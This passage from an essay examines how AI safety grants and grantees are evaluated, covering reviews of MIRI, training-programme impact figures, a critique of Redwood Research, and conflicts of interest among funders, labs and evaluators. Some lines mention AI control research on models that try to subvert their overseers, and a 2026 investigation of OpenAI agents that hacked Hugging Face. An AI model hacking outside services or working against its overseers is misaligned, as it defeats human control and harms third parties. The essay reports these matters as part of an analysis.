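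The advisers were mostly unimpressed. Open Philanthropy summed up their view by comparing the total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. They generally doubted that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for making AI safe, though some thought it could help. Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 for one year instead of the larger grant. It gave that much because it was unsure of its own assessment, valued MIRI's early role in drawing attention to the subject, and wanted to compensate MIRI for the time its staff had spent on the review.

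MIRI (2016) told its supporters that the reviews were "generally negative" and that the criticisms were reasonable. It also argued that two of the papers had led directly to something better, logical induction, which is a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Nate Soares (2016), then MIRI's executive director, agreed in a point-by-point reply, *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, that neither paper was particularly compelling on its own. He thought their value lay in the relationship between them, which a reviewer who saw only one would have missed.

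Before the reviews came in, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to predict them, to help it interpret the results. For one of the papers on probability, Soares gave a 20 percent chance that an outside reviewer would call it good, 60 percent "meh" and 20 percent bad. MIRI also predicted that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for. If MIRI was right, the reviews were weak evidence of the work's quality, because good and bad work would have got similar verdicts. But any research group could make the same claim about its critics.

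One of the reviews counts slightly against MIRI's argument. Soares had predicted only a 10 percent chance that a paper about software that checks mathematical proofs would be rated "good", but its outside reviewer thought it was impressive work that relatively few computer scientists could have done. Proof-checking is an established field with its own conferences, and reviewers may have been able to recognise good work from MIRI when it was close to work they already knew.

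The academics never saw logical induction, the result that MIRI considered its best, because it wasn't written up yet and MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it. The following year, a well-regarded outside machine learning researcher reviewed it very positively. Largely because of this review, Open Philanthropy renewed its support at $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the previous annual amount, although most of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical.

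That could be consistent. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether MIRI's work had a real chance of being extremely valuable, and one excellent researcher's enthusiasm is decent evidence that it did. But a funder that asks enough people will eventually find an enthusiast for almost anything. To decide how much weight to give this review, a reader would need to know how many other people of similar standing Open Philanthropy had asked.

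### Training programmes and their alumni

Training programmes judge their success by what participants go on to do, which sounds easier to check than the quality of a proof. AI Safety Camp brings together small teams, mostly of newcomers, to work on research projects for a few months. Its organisers paid $10,000 to Arb Research, a consultancy, to assess its impact. Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin, who published the results in 2024, tried to estimate how many participants had become AI safety researchers who wouldn't have done so without the camp. They surveyed everyone who had ever taken part and separately looked up the careers and publications of 101 people from three earlier camps. This gave them four different answers:

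| What they counted | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents who called the camp pivotal | 4 of 24 | 16.7% |
| The same, if the camp made no difference to anyone who didn't reply | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |
| People who first published on AI after the camp | 21 of 101 | 20.8% |
| The same, leaving out those who already had related research experience | 8 of 101 | 7.9% |

The first two rows differ because of *non-response*, as only about one participant in ten answered the survey. People who now work in AI safety are probably easier to reach than those who left the field, and more inclined to reply to a former organiser. If all 225 people who didn't reply had owed their career to the camp, the share would have been 92 percent, so the survey alone rules out very little. Looking participants up avoids this problem because it also covers those who didn't reply.

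Holton and Yagudin trusted the 7.9 percent figure most and settled on a range of 5 to 10 percent. With about 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000, the cost per new researcher is $6,000 to $60,000. At 1.6 percent, it would be $37,500 to $187,500.

The report disclosed that Arb's two directors had attended the camp and had friends there. One of them, Gavin Leech, credited the camp in the survey with his move into AI safety, and the report cites him as a typical example of the researchers the camp produces. Holton, who led the investigation, had no connection with the camp. The organisers commented on a draft. One organiser later agreed that all this justified some scepticism about the report, but said they had wanted neutral research and would not have wanted Arb to hide anything bad.

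This kind of conflict of interest matters most where the numbers depend on judgement, as the 7.9 percent does. Someone had to decide which of the 21 people would probably have published anyway. Nobody can observe what participants would have done without the camp, so a better method would be to compare them with a *comparison group* of similar people who didn't attend. Suppose 30 of 100 participants become researchers, but so do 20 of 100 applicants whom the programme only just rejected. The programme then made a difference to about 10 people, not 30. Even this method might not have worked for the first camp, in 2018, because Leech recalled that it accepted about 80 percent of applicants.

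MATS, a larger and more selective programme that pairs trainee researchers with experienced mentors, publishes figures on its own alumni. In its *Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024), 78 percent of respondents said they were working on AI alignment. The 72 respondents made up only 46 percent of the alumni from its first four rounds, so the true share could have been anywhere from 36 to 90 percent, depending on what the others were doing. In late 2025 Ryan Kidd, one of the programme's directors, instead looked up alumni on LinkedIn and personal websites. He found 242 of the 292 who had finished before 2025, and about 80 percent of them were working on AI safety. This method largely deals with non-response, because the share of all alumni working on AI safety would be about 66 percent if none of the 50 missing people were, and 83 percent if all of them were.

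The outside check doesn't supply the missing comparison group. MATS selects people who are already keen and able, and many of them would presumably have found work in AI safety anyway. Kidd accepted this in a reply to the Arb report, but argued that much of MATS's effect comes from speeding up people who would otherwise take much longer to become competent researchers. In Kidd's view, the right comparison is with junior researchers who get a grant, move to a city where others do such work, and hope that a mentor answers their emails. That seems fair, but a count of alumni in AI safety jobs can't measure the speed-up, because someone who started two years sooner thanks to MATS is counted the same as someone who would have started on the same day without it.

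### An anonymous critique of Redwood Research

The harshest public assessment of an AI safety grantee was the uncommissioned work of volunteers. In March 2023 Omega, an anonymous account shared by several people, posted a long critique of Redwood Research on the Effective Altruism Forum. Redwood, a nonprofit founded in 2021, had received about $21 million, nearly all of it from Open Philanthropy. About a third was for running a shared office. The critics drew on Redwood's publications, conversations with current and former staff, and the opinions of reviewers who had seen some of its unpublished work. They sent Redwood a draft before posting. Omega later said the critique took 50 hours or more, about half the time Dewey had spent on MIRI's agenda alone.

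Omega thought that Redwood had produced some useful research, but too little for the money. The critics' favourite paper traced how a small language model picks the right name to complete a sentence. They considered it no more impressive than one written mainly by two independent researchers and another by two doctoral students. They also said that Redwood had 3.5 times the funding of an academic centre at Berkeley, but not 3.5 times the output. That ratio seems to include the money for the shared office. Without that money, Redwood had about 2.4 times the centre's funding. The critics acknowledged that Redwood compared better when judged by its number of researchers.

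Omega's most specific criticism was of Redwood's first big project, which tried to train a language model so reliable that it would never continue a story by having someone get hurt. The project fell well short of that goal. Omega found this unsurprising because similar efforts elsewhere had been failing for nearly a decade, and thought Redwood could have saved considerable time and money by reading more and getting more advice from specialists. Omega also argued that Redwood's close ties to its main funder might have made unbiased evaluation harder.

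Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, conceded that the rate of research output was too low and that the most important error had been to grow too quickly. But Thomas didn't think Redwood's mistakes came from ignorance of the field. Before starting the project, Thomas wrote, Redwood had read the relevant literature, including the papers the critics linked to, and had discussed the plan with experts. Thomas also said that the critics had picked the wrong paper, because Redwood considered its most significant work to be a method for testing explanations of what happens inside a neural network. Omega thought this work was more novel but wasn't sure that it would prove practical.

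Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, objected to how the critics had judged the failed project. Steinhardt wrote that after any ambitious project fails, someone can tell a convincing story about why the failure was obvious. People had advised against many of Steinhardt's own most successful projects on similar grounds. The critics then revised the passage to say they objected to how Redwood had carried out the project, not to its choice of problem. Both sides had a point, and the published record wasn't enough to settle how much Redwood should have foreseen. The timing of the critique also matters, because Redwood is now better known for its work on AI control than for anything the critics assessed. Its first paper on the subject, which is about getting useful work safely from models that may be trying to subvert their overseers, came out that December.

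Because the critics were anonymous, readers could not check their interests. They could not tell, for example, whether a researcher at a rival organisation had written the critique to win funding that would otherwise go to Redwood. *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces*, a response on the same forum, argued that people should be able to face their accusers, and called on the critics to disclose their funding, affiliations and conflicts of interest. But people who depend on the same few funders have good reason not to sign such a document. Anyone can read the papers, so much of the critique can be judged without knowing who wrote it, though the parts that rest on private conversations are harder to assess.

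### Checking the funders

Giving What We Can, a charity that advises donors, has tried to evaluate funders instead of individual grantees. In 2023 it looked at six organisations, including two funds concerned with global catastrophic risks. It spent about 10 researcher-days on each, including time for planning and correspondence.

One fund that outside evaluators have checked is the Emerging Challenges Fund, run by Longview Philanthropy. *Evaluation report* (Michael Townsend, 2023) describes what Longview let the evaluators see. They could read almost the whole internal case for several of the fund's grants, but for the rest they saw only what Longview had told its donors, which generally left out some of the considerations. Longview also shared some or all of its reasoning on six of its other grants or investigations, and it removed sensitive details from some of the files. The evaluators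 saw only one grant that Longview had considered thoroughly and then not funded, so they could say little about how well it decides which applicants to reject.

The evaluators were impressed by what they saw. They examined one technical grant in some depth and found no important gaps in the reasoning, but they lacked expertise in the subject and had to rely on Longview and its advisers for most of the key premises. For an older grant, Longview had forecast how the grantee would perform, but its follow-up documents did not fully assess whether the forecasts had come true. The evaluators checked the forecasts against public information and found that the grantee had done as well as Longview expected, or better. This was the only result they described checking themselves. Most of the evaluation was about whether Longview made decisions sensibly, which is useful to know but doesn't prove that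 the grants worked.

Townsend disclosed a conflict of interest. Giving What We Can had started the fund in 2022, asked Longview to choose its grants, and written its public reports until Longview took them over partway through the evaluation. The evaluation found that Longview's internal files usually discussed the case against a grant, but the public reports left it out. Townsend acknowledged that Giving What We Can itself was largely responsible for the omission.

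Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* found that the other fund, the LTFF, had good applicants and a sound basic process for choosing among them, but needed to record better reasons for its grants and respond to applicants faster. Giving What We Can couldn't find a justifiable reason to prefer either fund. It recommended both and split its own catastrophic-risk money equally between them.

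By autumn 2026, the LTFF had closed and the Emerging Challenges Fund was about to make its last grants. Giving What We Can approached eight potential replacements, but only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, which is unrelated to AI safety research, was available and ready for evaluation (*Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, 2026). The other seven were not necessarily avoiding scrutiny, since the Transformative AI Fund, for instance, has agreed to an evaluation in early 2027, when it should have some grants to assess.

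Until then, donors who want to support AI safety through a fund have no up-to-date evaluation from Giving What We Can. It doesn't think its favourable view of the LTFF applies to the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new team and a slightly different remit. It counts the LTFF managers' seed grant as a good sign, since they could have given the money directly to projects they chose. The managers probably know more about the new fund than most donors do, but their opinion is not independent, because EA Funds ran the old fund and runs the new one.

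### What evaluators could learn without the grantee's help

Some of these findings needed little or no cooperation from grantees. Anyone could have counted views of Miles's videos, or noticed that Redwood had only two papers accepted at conferences. Evaluators could also look up a training programme's participants if they had a list of names. Such counts are hard for a grantee to distort, but they are weak evidence of the work's quality, and they leave gaps where grantees have published little.

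Evaluators had to fill those gaps by asking the people they were evaluating. MIRI chose which results to submit, and the academics did not see the one it considered best because MIRI had requested confidentiality. AI Safety Camp participants decided whether to answer the survey. Longview decided which files Giving What We Can could read and what to remove from them. Even an honest organisation will find it easier to share a tidy file on a successful grant than a thin file on an unsuccessful one.

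The Redwood critique also brought out information by prompting a reply, in which Thomas disclosed that Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had expressed concerns several times that Redwood was growing too fast. This was more useful than much of what the critics had pieced together in 50 hours, because it showed that the funder had seen the problem and that Redwood had gone ahead anyway. Outsiders could not have learned it from Redwood's papers, and Redwood had not disclosed it before the critique appeared.

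## Why do funders not share what they know about applicants?

Before the critique appeared, another funder considering a grant to Redwood would have found nothing public about Open Philanthropy's concerns. A funder that investigates an applicant learns things the next funder would want to know, but usually keeps them to itself.

Linch (2023), then a grantmaker at the LTFF, wrote *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* for new grantmakers and wealthy donors who wanted to choose their own grants. (Longtermist grantmaking aims to improve the distant future, and includes much of the funding for AI safety.) Linch warned that if a fairly well-known project still had no money, there was a decent chance that other funders had already considered and rejected it.

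### Reasons for keeping rejections private

An assessment may depend on private information that a funder can't pass on. Writing up the reasons takes time, and a funder that criticises a small applicant in public looks like a bully and makes people angry. Publishing rejections could also start an *information cascade*, in which each funder says no mainly because the last one did. Promising people might not apply if a failed application could damage their reputation. Sometimes funders don't share what they know because nobody asks. Linch found that other funders often didn't think to check whether the LTFF had rejected a project, and applicants didn't always mention it.

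Linch gave some anonymised examples, with a few details changed. An academic asked for money for what the application called a new line of research. None of the LTFF's grantmakers knew the field, so Linch found a respected scientist in a neighbouring one, who said the idea was already common there. Another applicant sounded clever and had a promising plan, but had produced nothing with an earlier LTFF grant, not even a negative result, and had never explained why. In a third case, several donors said they had funded projects because they were confident the LTFF would, and they could move faster than the LTFF. A fund manager checked and found that the LTFF had already rejected some of them.

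One example suggests a reason not to share concerns. Linch had some minor concerns about an applicant and was starting to look into them when another grantmaker funded the project, apparently without the same checks. The concerns turned out not to matter. If Linch had passed them on, a sound project might have lost its funding.

Linch picked these cases partly because they were interesting. Most of the LTFF's rejections were duller and happened because the likely results didn't seem to justify the cost.

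### What the next funder sees

Suppose 100 people apply to an established fund, and 20 of them have a serious hidden problem, such as faked data in earlier work. The fund detects 10 of these and rejects them. It can't tell the other 10 from the 80 sound applicants, so it funds 60 percent of each group. Everyone it rejects then applies to a new donor, who knows none of this.

| | Sound | Serious problem | Share with a problem |
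|---|---|---|---|
| Apply to the established fund | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Receive a grant from it | 48 | 6 | 11% |
| Go on to the new donor | 32 | 14 | 30% |

If the fund told the donor which ten applicants it had found problems with, the donor could turn them down. Of the 36 applicants left, four would have a problem. That is 11 percent, the same as for the established fund. A donor who repeated the fund's checks would end up with the same rate, so adverse selection mainly hurts funders who check less carefully than those before them.

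The problem also gets worse as the established fund funds a larger share of applicants. If it gave money to 90 percent of the applicants it had no doubts about, the donor would see eight sound applicants and 11 (58 percent) with problems. Coefficient Giving's rapid growth could therefore make the remaining applicants riskier for other funders, at least in areas where it has looked at most applicants.

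Still, seven in ten rejected applicants in the original example are sound, and a donor who turned them all away would miss some good projects. Six of the thirteen funders that Manifund lists accept general applications, so a sound applicant who is rejected once can try several others.

A donor has some reason for caution even without knowing that anyone else rejected a project. Zach Stein-Perlman (2026) points out in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* that if other funders could have paid for a project, a grant makes a difference only when none of them wanted to. Some of them may have known something the donor doesn't. Stein-Perlman suggests asking them, though they may be unable to explain fully because part of the reason is secret.

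The absence of a grant can also reveal very little about an applicant. In the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, the blogger Scott Alexander, an occasional SFF recommender, asked why several good organisations could still use another $10 million each when Coefficient had so much to give. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient replied that an organisation might want other donors, that the extra money might do less good than Coefficient's other options, or that the request might be waiting in a queue. Muehlhauser was happy to fund many of SFF's grantees, but had specific information that counted against some of them. Another reader suggested that Coefficient tell SFF which explanation applied to which applicant.

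A large donor may also have preferences that have little to do with quality. Forethought researches how to navigate the transition to superintelligent AI. Its public appeal, *Forethought has room for more funding*, said that Coefficient and Longview Philanthropy were both recommending Forethought to donors, but that it didn't fit the preferences of Good Ventures, Coefficient's main source of money. Forethought's head couldn't say why it didn't fit.

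### Do a few bad grants matter?

Austin Chen of Manifund replied to Linch that adverse selection probably didn't deserve much of Manifund's effort. Chen compared grants like these to investments in very young companies. An investor can lose everything on 99 start-ups and still do well if the hundredth is Facebook, so investors should worry about missing Facebook. Chen's own company, the prediction market Manifold, looked "pretty sketchy" when it applied to Scott Alexander's grants programme. Alexander funded it, though two other programmes turned it down.

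Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, objected that an investor can lose only the money invested, whereas a bad grant can do harm. It might pay for combative, unconvincing outreach, or support someone who is careless with dangerous information. Chen accepted this and gave two invented examples of 100 projects to show when it matters. In both, 95 projects achieve nothing. In the first, one project is worth 1,000 points and four do 100 points of harm each, so funding everything gains 600 points. In the second, two projects are worth 1,000 points each and three do 1,000 points of harm each, so funding everything loses 1,000 points.

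In the first version, a check that removed all four harmful projects would gain 400 points, so it would be worth having only if it had less than a 40 percent chance of also removing the great one. In the second, the check would be worth having even if it also removed both great projects, because funding nothing is better than losing 1,000 points. Chen thought the first version was closer to the truth, because the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm, and often don't look very good at the start.

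But Chen's totals are for a funder who sees all 100 projects. Suppose the established fund gets to the first set before Manifund, rejects two of the four harmful projects and funds 60 percent of the rest. Manifund then has a 40 percent chance of finding the great project still there, along with an average of 2.8 harmful ones. Funding everything that remains would gain 120 points on average instead of 600. If great projects look so odd that the established fund always rejects them, the average gain is 720. Chen's argument is therefore much stronger for projects that other funders are likely to misjudge than for conventional projects that they would recognise as good.

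Some of Manifund's regrantors seem to choose projects with this in mind. In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, Joel Becker described supporting two projects that Open Philanthropy had "sort of" passed on, and leaving some exciting ones to funders who could evaluate them more easily.

The argument resumed when *Announcing Manival* (Nottingham, 2025) introduced an automated grant evaluator that Chen had helped to build. Chen still thought the losses from adverse selection were negligible compared with the benefits of growing the field, but wasn't very confident of this. Trevor Levin, then at Open Philanthropy, agreed that there were bigger problems, but would worry more when the grant was large, the organisation had existed for a while or the project was risky. This seems right, because a large grant can put the wrong person in charge of a whole organisation, and the longer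 an organisation has been looking for money, the more funders have had a chance to turn it down.

### What private references cost

Scott Alexander asked Linch why grantmakers didn't have a private chat channel where they could ask each other about an applicant. Linch replied that they were working on something similar, which might include the LTFF, Open Philanthropy and Manifund. Caleb Parikh, who worked with Linch at EA Funds, added that the LTFF and one Open Philanthropy team had been comparing notes semi-systematically for about a year, but that data protection made this hard for most applications.

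A channel like this would help the new donor in the example avoid the ten applicants the fund had caught. But a commenter, Yellow, pointed out that if a judgement is too private or too harsh to publish, the same objections apply to spreading it in private. An applicant can't correct a mistake in a conversation they don't know about. The funder that rejected them may not tell them why, either. Linch once wrote detailed feedback for an applicant but was talked out of sending it. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, warned applicants that most of them would get no feedback on their initial submissions.

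In private channels, people can also count one opinion several times. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an applicant has a serious problem, then hears a negative opinion of a kind that applicants with such problems attract three times as often as sound applicants do. The donor's estimate should rise to 43 percent. If the donor hears that same opinion from three funders and treats it as three independent opinions, the estimate will rise to 87 percent. Favourable opinions spread as well. According to *Manifund 2025 regrants*, early comments from two regrantors probably helped Timaeus to raise more from SFF. Those comments were public, so SFF's recommenders could see who had made them.

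People with few contacts in the field are at a disadvantage too. One of Linch's applicants wanted to re-examine AI safety from an academic perspective rare in the field. Linch found an acquaintance in the same general discipline, who didn't know the applicant's specialism but thought the published work lacked rigour. The acquaintance may well have been right, but a better-connected applicant would have had several people who knew the work. Coefficient's call for proposals preferred project leaders with a track record and suggested that others name experienced advisers, which is easier for people who already know some. A new donor may not be able to tell whether a glowing reference comes from a friend, especially now that Open Philanthropy has stopped publishing its staff's relationships with grantees.

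Linch proposed that funders mainly tell each other what the other couldn't find out alone. They wouldn't mention that a proposal had fallen short of their own standard, that published work was poor, or that a family tragedy the grantee had told them about in confidence had stopped a project. They would share judgements of unpublished work and experts' opinions from unfamiliar fields. They would also share their conclusions about an applicant's character, even if they couldn't pass on the evidence. That is troubling, because conclusions without evidence are the hardest for another funder to check.

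Yellow would have funders publicly expose plagiarism and faked data but judge most other matters for themselves. That is fairer to applicants, but the next funder would have to discover on its own that the academic's supposedly new idea was old.

### What funders tell one another now

Checks between funders have been inconsistent. By August 2023, Manifund had made about 20 grants and had asked the LTFF or Lightspeed Grants about two of them. Chen thought checks were worthwhile for grants above about $50,000, but not worth the delay and interruptions for smaller ones. A fund that works in rounds can send a colleague 40 names at once, whereas Manifund makes grants all year and would have to ask about each applicant separately.

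*Lightcone Commons* has the most systematic arrangement. Its funders can read every application and almost all of the evaluations before committing any money. The platform has also imported applications from the LTFF, Manifund and grantmaking.ai, a newer site for AI safety funding. No funder can block another's grant, so one person's low opinion doesn't rule out funding for an applicant. But evaluators decide who may read their notes, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the platform, expects more of them to restrict access if more funders join.

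Others would like more of this sharing to be public. Chen suggested a channel where only grantmakers could post but anyone could read. *We're building grantmaking.ai* invites reviewers to publish their opinions and build a track record. Publishing opinions would let applicants reply, but people will probably be more willing to post praise than criticism, for much the same reasons that the LTFF kept its rejections private.

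Funders share good news more freely than bad. In *Coefficient Giving RFP*, a 2026 call for proposals on global health and AI, Coefficient told applicants that it might send promising projects it couldn't support to other funders. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* noted that SFF has published a list of organisations that would have received more if SFF had given away another $5 million or $10 million. Donors don't learn from either practice why a funder rejected an applicant. The Gates Foundation tells applicants to one of its programmes that it may share what they send with co-funders and that they should assume nothing is confidential.

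Coefficient Giving offers anyone giving at least $250,000 a year a tailored list of grants and help with evaluating other grants. In October 2025 it was advising more than 20 people on AI safety, according to its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). For smaller donors, it publishes staff suggestions with very brief reasons, which it doesn't expect to persuade readers who don't already trust the staff member who made the suggestion.

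Advice of this kind lets donors benefit from what Coefficient knows about applicants without Coefficient having to publish it, but they may also repeat its mistakes. Coefficient has admitted that it was slow to act on the view that advances in AI were making technical safety research more valuable. It said it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which makes its own decisions, was already paying for some of this research. A donor who had relied only on Coefficient's advice would probably have been slow as well.

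## How close are funders, evaluators and grantees?

Funders who share their views of an applicant have often worked with the applicant or with one another. Open Philanthropy required its grant investigators to keep a list of relationships that might cause a conflict of interest, including those with family, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, professional mentors and anyone who supported the investigator financially. AI safety has public examples of several of these ties, and of shared offices, board seats and advisory roles.

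### People who change roles

Ties through past jobs are the easiest to document. Page Hedley was a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, then ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, and is now the head and co-founder of Guidelight. Bak-Coleman (2026) used this career in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* to argue that the organisations that assess AI companies are closely tied to those companies and to charities linked with effective altruism. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of AI safety's early donors and staff came from it.) Bak-Coleman is a critic who chose examples to support an argument, so the examples don't show how common such careers are.

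These organisations mostly evaluate AI models and companies, not grants. They matter to funders because many are grantees and employ former grantmakers. One of the best known is METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI companies are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. Its founder, Beth Barnes, was one of six recommenders in a 2021 Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) round, and METR now lists SFF's recommendations among its funding sources.

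One person can also hold two of these roles at once. Oliver Habryka was a recommender in the same round, and Lightcone, which Habryka runs, was an applicant. SFF's rules let a recommender with a conflict of interest answer questions about an applicant, but not join the discussion or fund the applicant.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the Open Philanthropy staff who had warned Redwood Research about its growth, now works at METR. In the summer of 2026, Cotra, a METR colleague and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its AI agents had come to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Open Philanthropy had provided almost all of Redwood's funding, so a former employee of the funder was working alongside an employee of its grantee. This overlap illustrates how few people do this work, though it doesn't make their findings about OpenAI any less reliable.

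### Why a small field produces ties

In a small field, the chance that a judge has a tie to an applicant rises quickly as more people are involved on either side. Suppose a field has 1,000 people, each of whom knows 50 of the others well enough to have to declare it. If a funder picks six judges at random, the chance that at least one has a tie to a particular applicant is about one in four. If the application comes from a team of four, the chance of a tie to at least one member is about 71 percent. In a field of 10,000 people where each person still knew only 50 others, the figures would be about 3 and 11 percent.

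Funders look for evaluators who understand the research. Most people gain that understanding by working with others who do the research, so evaluators are more likely to have ties to grantees. Many people in the field also live or work around Berkeley, California.

A funder could insist on evaluators who have never worked with the applicant, but it might not find many. If only ten people understand a technique well and six of them have worked with the applicant, the funder has four to choose from. Some of them may be competing with the applicant for the same money, which is also a conflict of interest.

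### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory little more than a year old. The grant began a partnership in which Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee its safety and governance work with one other board member.

Open Philanthropy disclosed several personal ties on its web page about the grant to OpenAI. OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. (Christiano was one of the advisers who had reviewed MIRI's research the year before.) Both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. OpenAI staff reviewed the page before Open Philanthropy published it.

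OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about possible funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing this grant. Open Philanthropy's staff then visited OpenAI's office and talked to its leaders. They also consulted Open Philanthropy's technical advisers and other organisations, including AI laboratories and safety groups.

Open Philanthropy made the grant mainly for the partnership with OpenAI, rather than for the work the money would pay for. OpenAI's backers had already pledged $1 billion. Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI might become very important and wanted a say in how it handled safety and governance. It also expected to learn more about AI research by being closely involved. When OpenAI launched, it had stressed the value of distributing AI widely, which Open Philanthropy thought might prove dangerous. By 2017 Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear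 disagreement, but it expected that some might arise.

On this reasoning, the purpose of the grant was a close relationship with the grantee. That makes the grant hard to judge by the usual standard that a funder should keep some distance from the organisations it pays. It also meant that anyone at Open Philanthropy who later asked whether the partnership was working would have had to rely heavily on Karnofsky, whose own work on the board was part of what they were assessing.

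Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that nothing in Open Philanthropy's description suggested that Karnofsky or the two advisers had stayed out of the investigation or the decision. One reader, who thought everyone involved worked for Open Philanthropy, didn't see the problem. A critic replied that Amodei and Christiano were employees of the organisation receiving the money. The critic argued that such cases undermine trust and make it harder for people to get serious concerns heard, but wasn't calling the grant unprincipled. If funders avoided even the appearance of impropriety, the critic said, nobody would have to work out how suspicious each case was.

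Some of what people now say about the grant comes from Open Philanthropy's own disclosures, and some of it is inference:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Two OpenAI researchers advised Open Philanthropy and lived with its executive director | Disclosed |
| The executive director was engaged to the sister of one of them | Disclosed |
| Open Philanthropy consulted its technical advisers about the grant | Disclosed |
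| Those advisers included the two OpenAI researchers | Inferred |
| Karnofsky took part in the decision | Inferred |
| The personal ties affected the decision | Inferred |

The inference about Karnofsky is strong. He ran the funder and the grant put him on the grantee's board, so it is hard to see how he could have stayed out of the decision, even if someone else did the investigation. The inference about the advisers is weaker, because Open Philanthropy had other advisers and did not say which ones it consulted. As for the last claim, a funder with no friends at OpenAI might also have wanted a board seat, although it might have found one harder to get.

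### From Open Philanthropy to Anthropic

Dario and Daniela Amodei were among those who left OpenAI in late 2020 and founded Anthropic, where Dario is now chief executive and Daniela is president. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. After a period as a visiting scholar at a think tank, he joined Anthropic in January 2025, by which time he and Daniela Amodei were married.

Anthropic did not announce the appointment but confirmed it the following month to Mathews and Goldman (2025), who reported it in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband to work on the company's AI safety strategy*. Karnofsky's title was "member of the technical staff", and he reported to Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. His work included the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its most powerful models.

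Joe Carlsmith made a similar move that autumn. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes his almost seven years at the funder and his new job helping to design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He showed the post to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it, but spoke only for himself.

Carlsmith had mainly done research at Open Philanthropy, on a team that examined the beliefs behind its choice of causes, such as how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. One of the team's early goals was to let a thoughtful reader who didn't trust the organisation's staff or advisers follow its reasoning and point out mistakes. Outsiders can check the team's reports in a way they can't check most grant decisions, whoever the authors now work for.

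These moves may affect grants to other organisations more than any funding for Anthropic itself. Suppose a research group asks Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) to fund an assessment of Anthropic's safety policies. The grantmaker would be deciding whether to fund scrutiny of work by Coefficient's co-founder and perhaps by a former colleague. There is no public evidence that Coefficient has turned down such a project for this reason. Its staff may also understand Anthropic better because they know people there, which would help them tell good proposals from bad ones.

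### METR and Constellation

METR has been unusually open about its staff's ties to the companies it evaluates. It wrote in one report that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it was working from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some employees of AI laboratories. Gyges (2026) quoted this statement in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* to argue that METR is not.

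Constellation, the shared office that Redwood Research used to run, has also had ties to funders. Redwood's anonymous critics reported in 2023 that many Open Philanthropy staff worked there, that Open Philanthropy paid Redwood for the space, and that one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives was on Redwood's board. A grantmaker working there could have met a grantee more often at lunch than at official check-ins. That might have given the grantmaker a better idea of how the work was going, but it would also have made it more awkward to refuse funding.

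In its statement, METR doesn't say how many of its staff have such ties, how close they are, or whether those people worked on the reports in question. "Strong social ties" could describe old university friends or something closer. Gyges argued that METR would probably have to recuse itself from assessing Anthropic if it had to be as independent as the law requires auditors to be. The comparison is reasonable, but whether METR would fail the test depends on details it hasn't published.

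Gyges also described links between METR and Coefficient. Open Philanthropy funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off, and several prominent METR employees used to hold prominent jobs at Open Philanthropy. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a Coefficient-funded programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Gyges suspected a tacit understanding that the money would end up at METR, but admitted having no proof.

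METR also depends on the companies for access. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, explains that METR needs strong working relationships with companies and that this influenced how it worked. Companies could withdraw from the exercise without METR telling anyone. METR set a fairly high bar for objecting when a company wanted to remove something from the report. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

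METR gave a similar warning about the Hugging Face investigation in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It acknowledged that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders to investigate in future had affected its decisions about drafting and redactions. It stood by its conclusions in both reports. Open Philanthropy's staff had a similar concern when they decided against letting outsiders score their forecasts.

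These ties have become more important as companies give evaluators more access. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic wanted evaluators to be independent, which included owning no shares in the company they assess. Friendships are harder to define and rule out than shareholdings. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argued that the independence guidelines of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations, are too lenient on family, friends and colleagues. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reported that officials and companies in Washington have also been debating whom to trust to evaluate AI. Critics have attacked some evaluators for being too close to effective altruism.

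### How acquaintance affects SFF's recommendations

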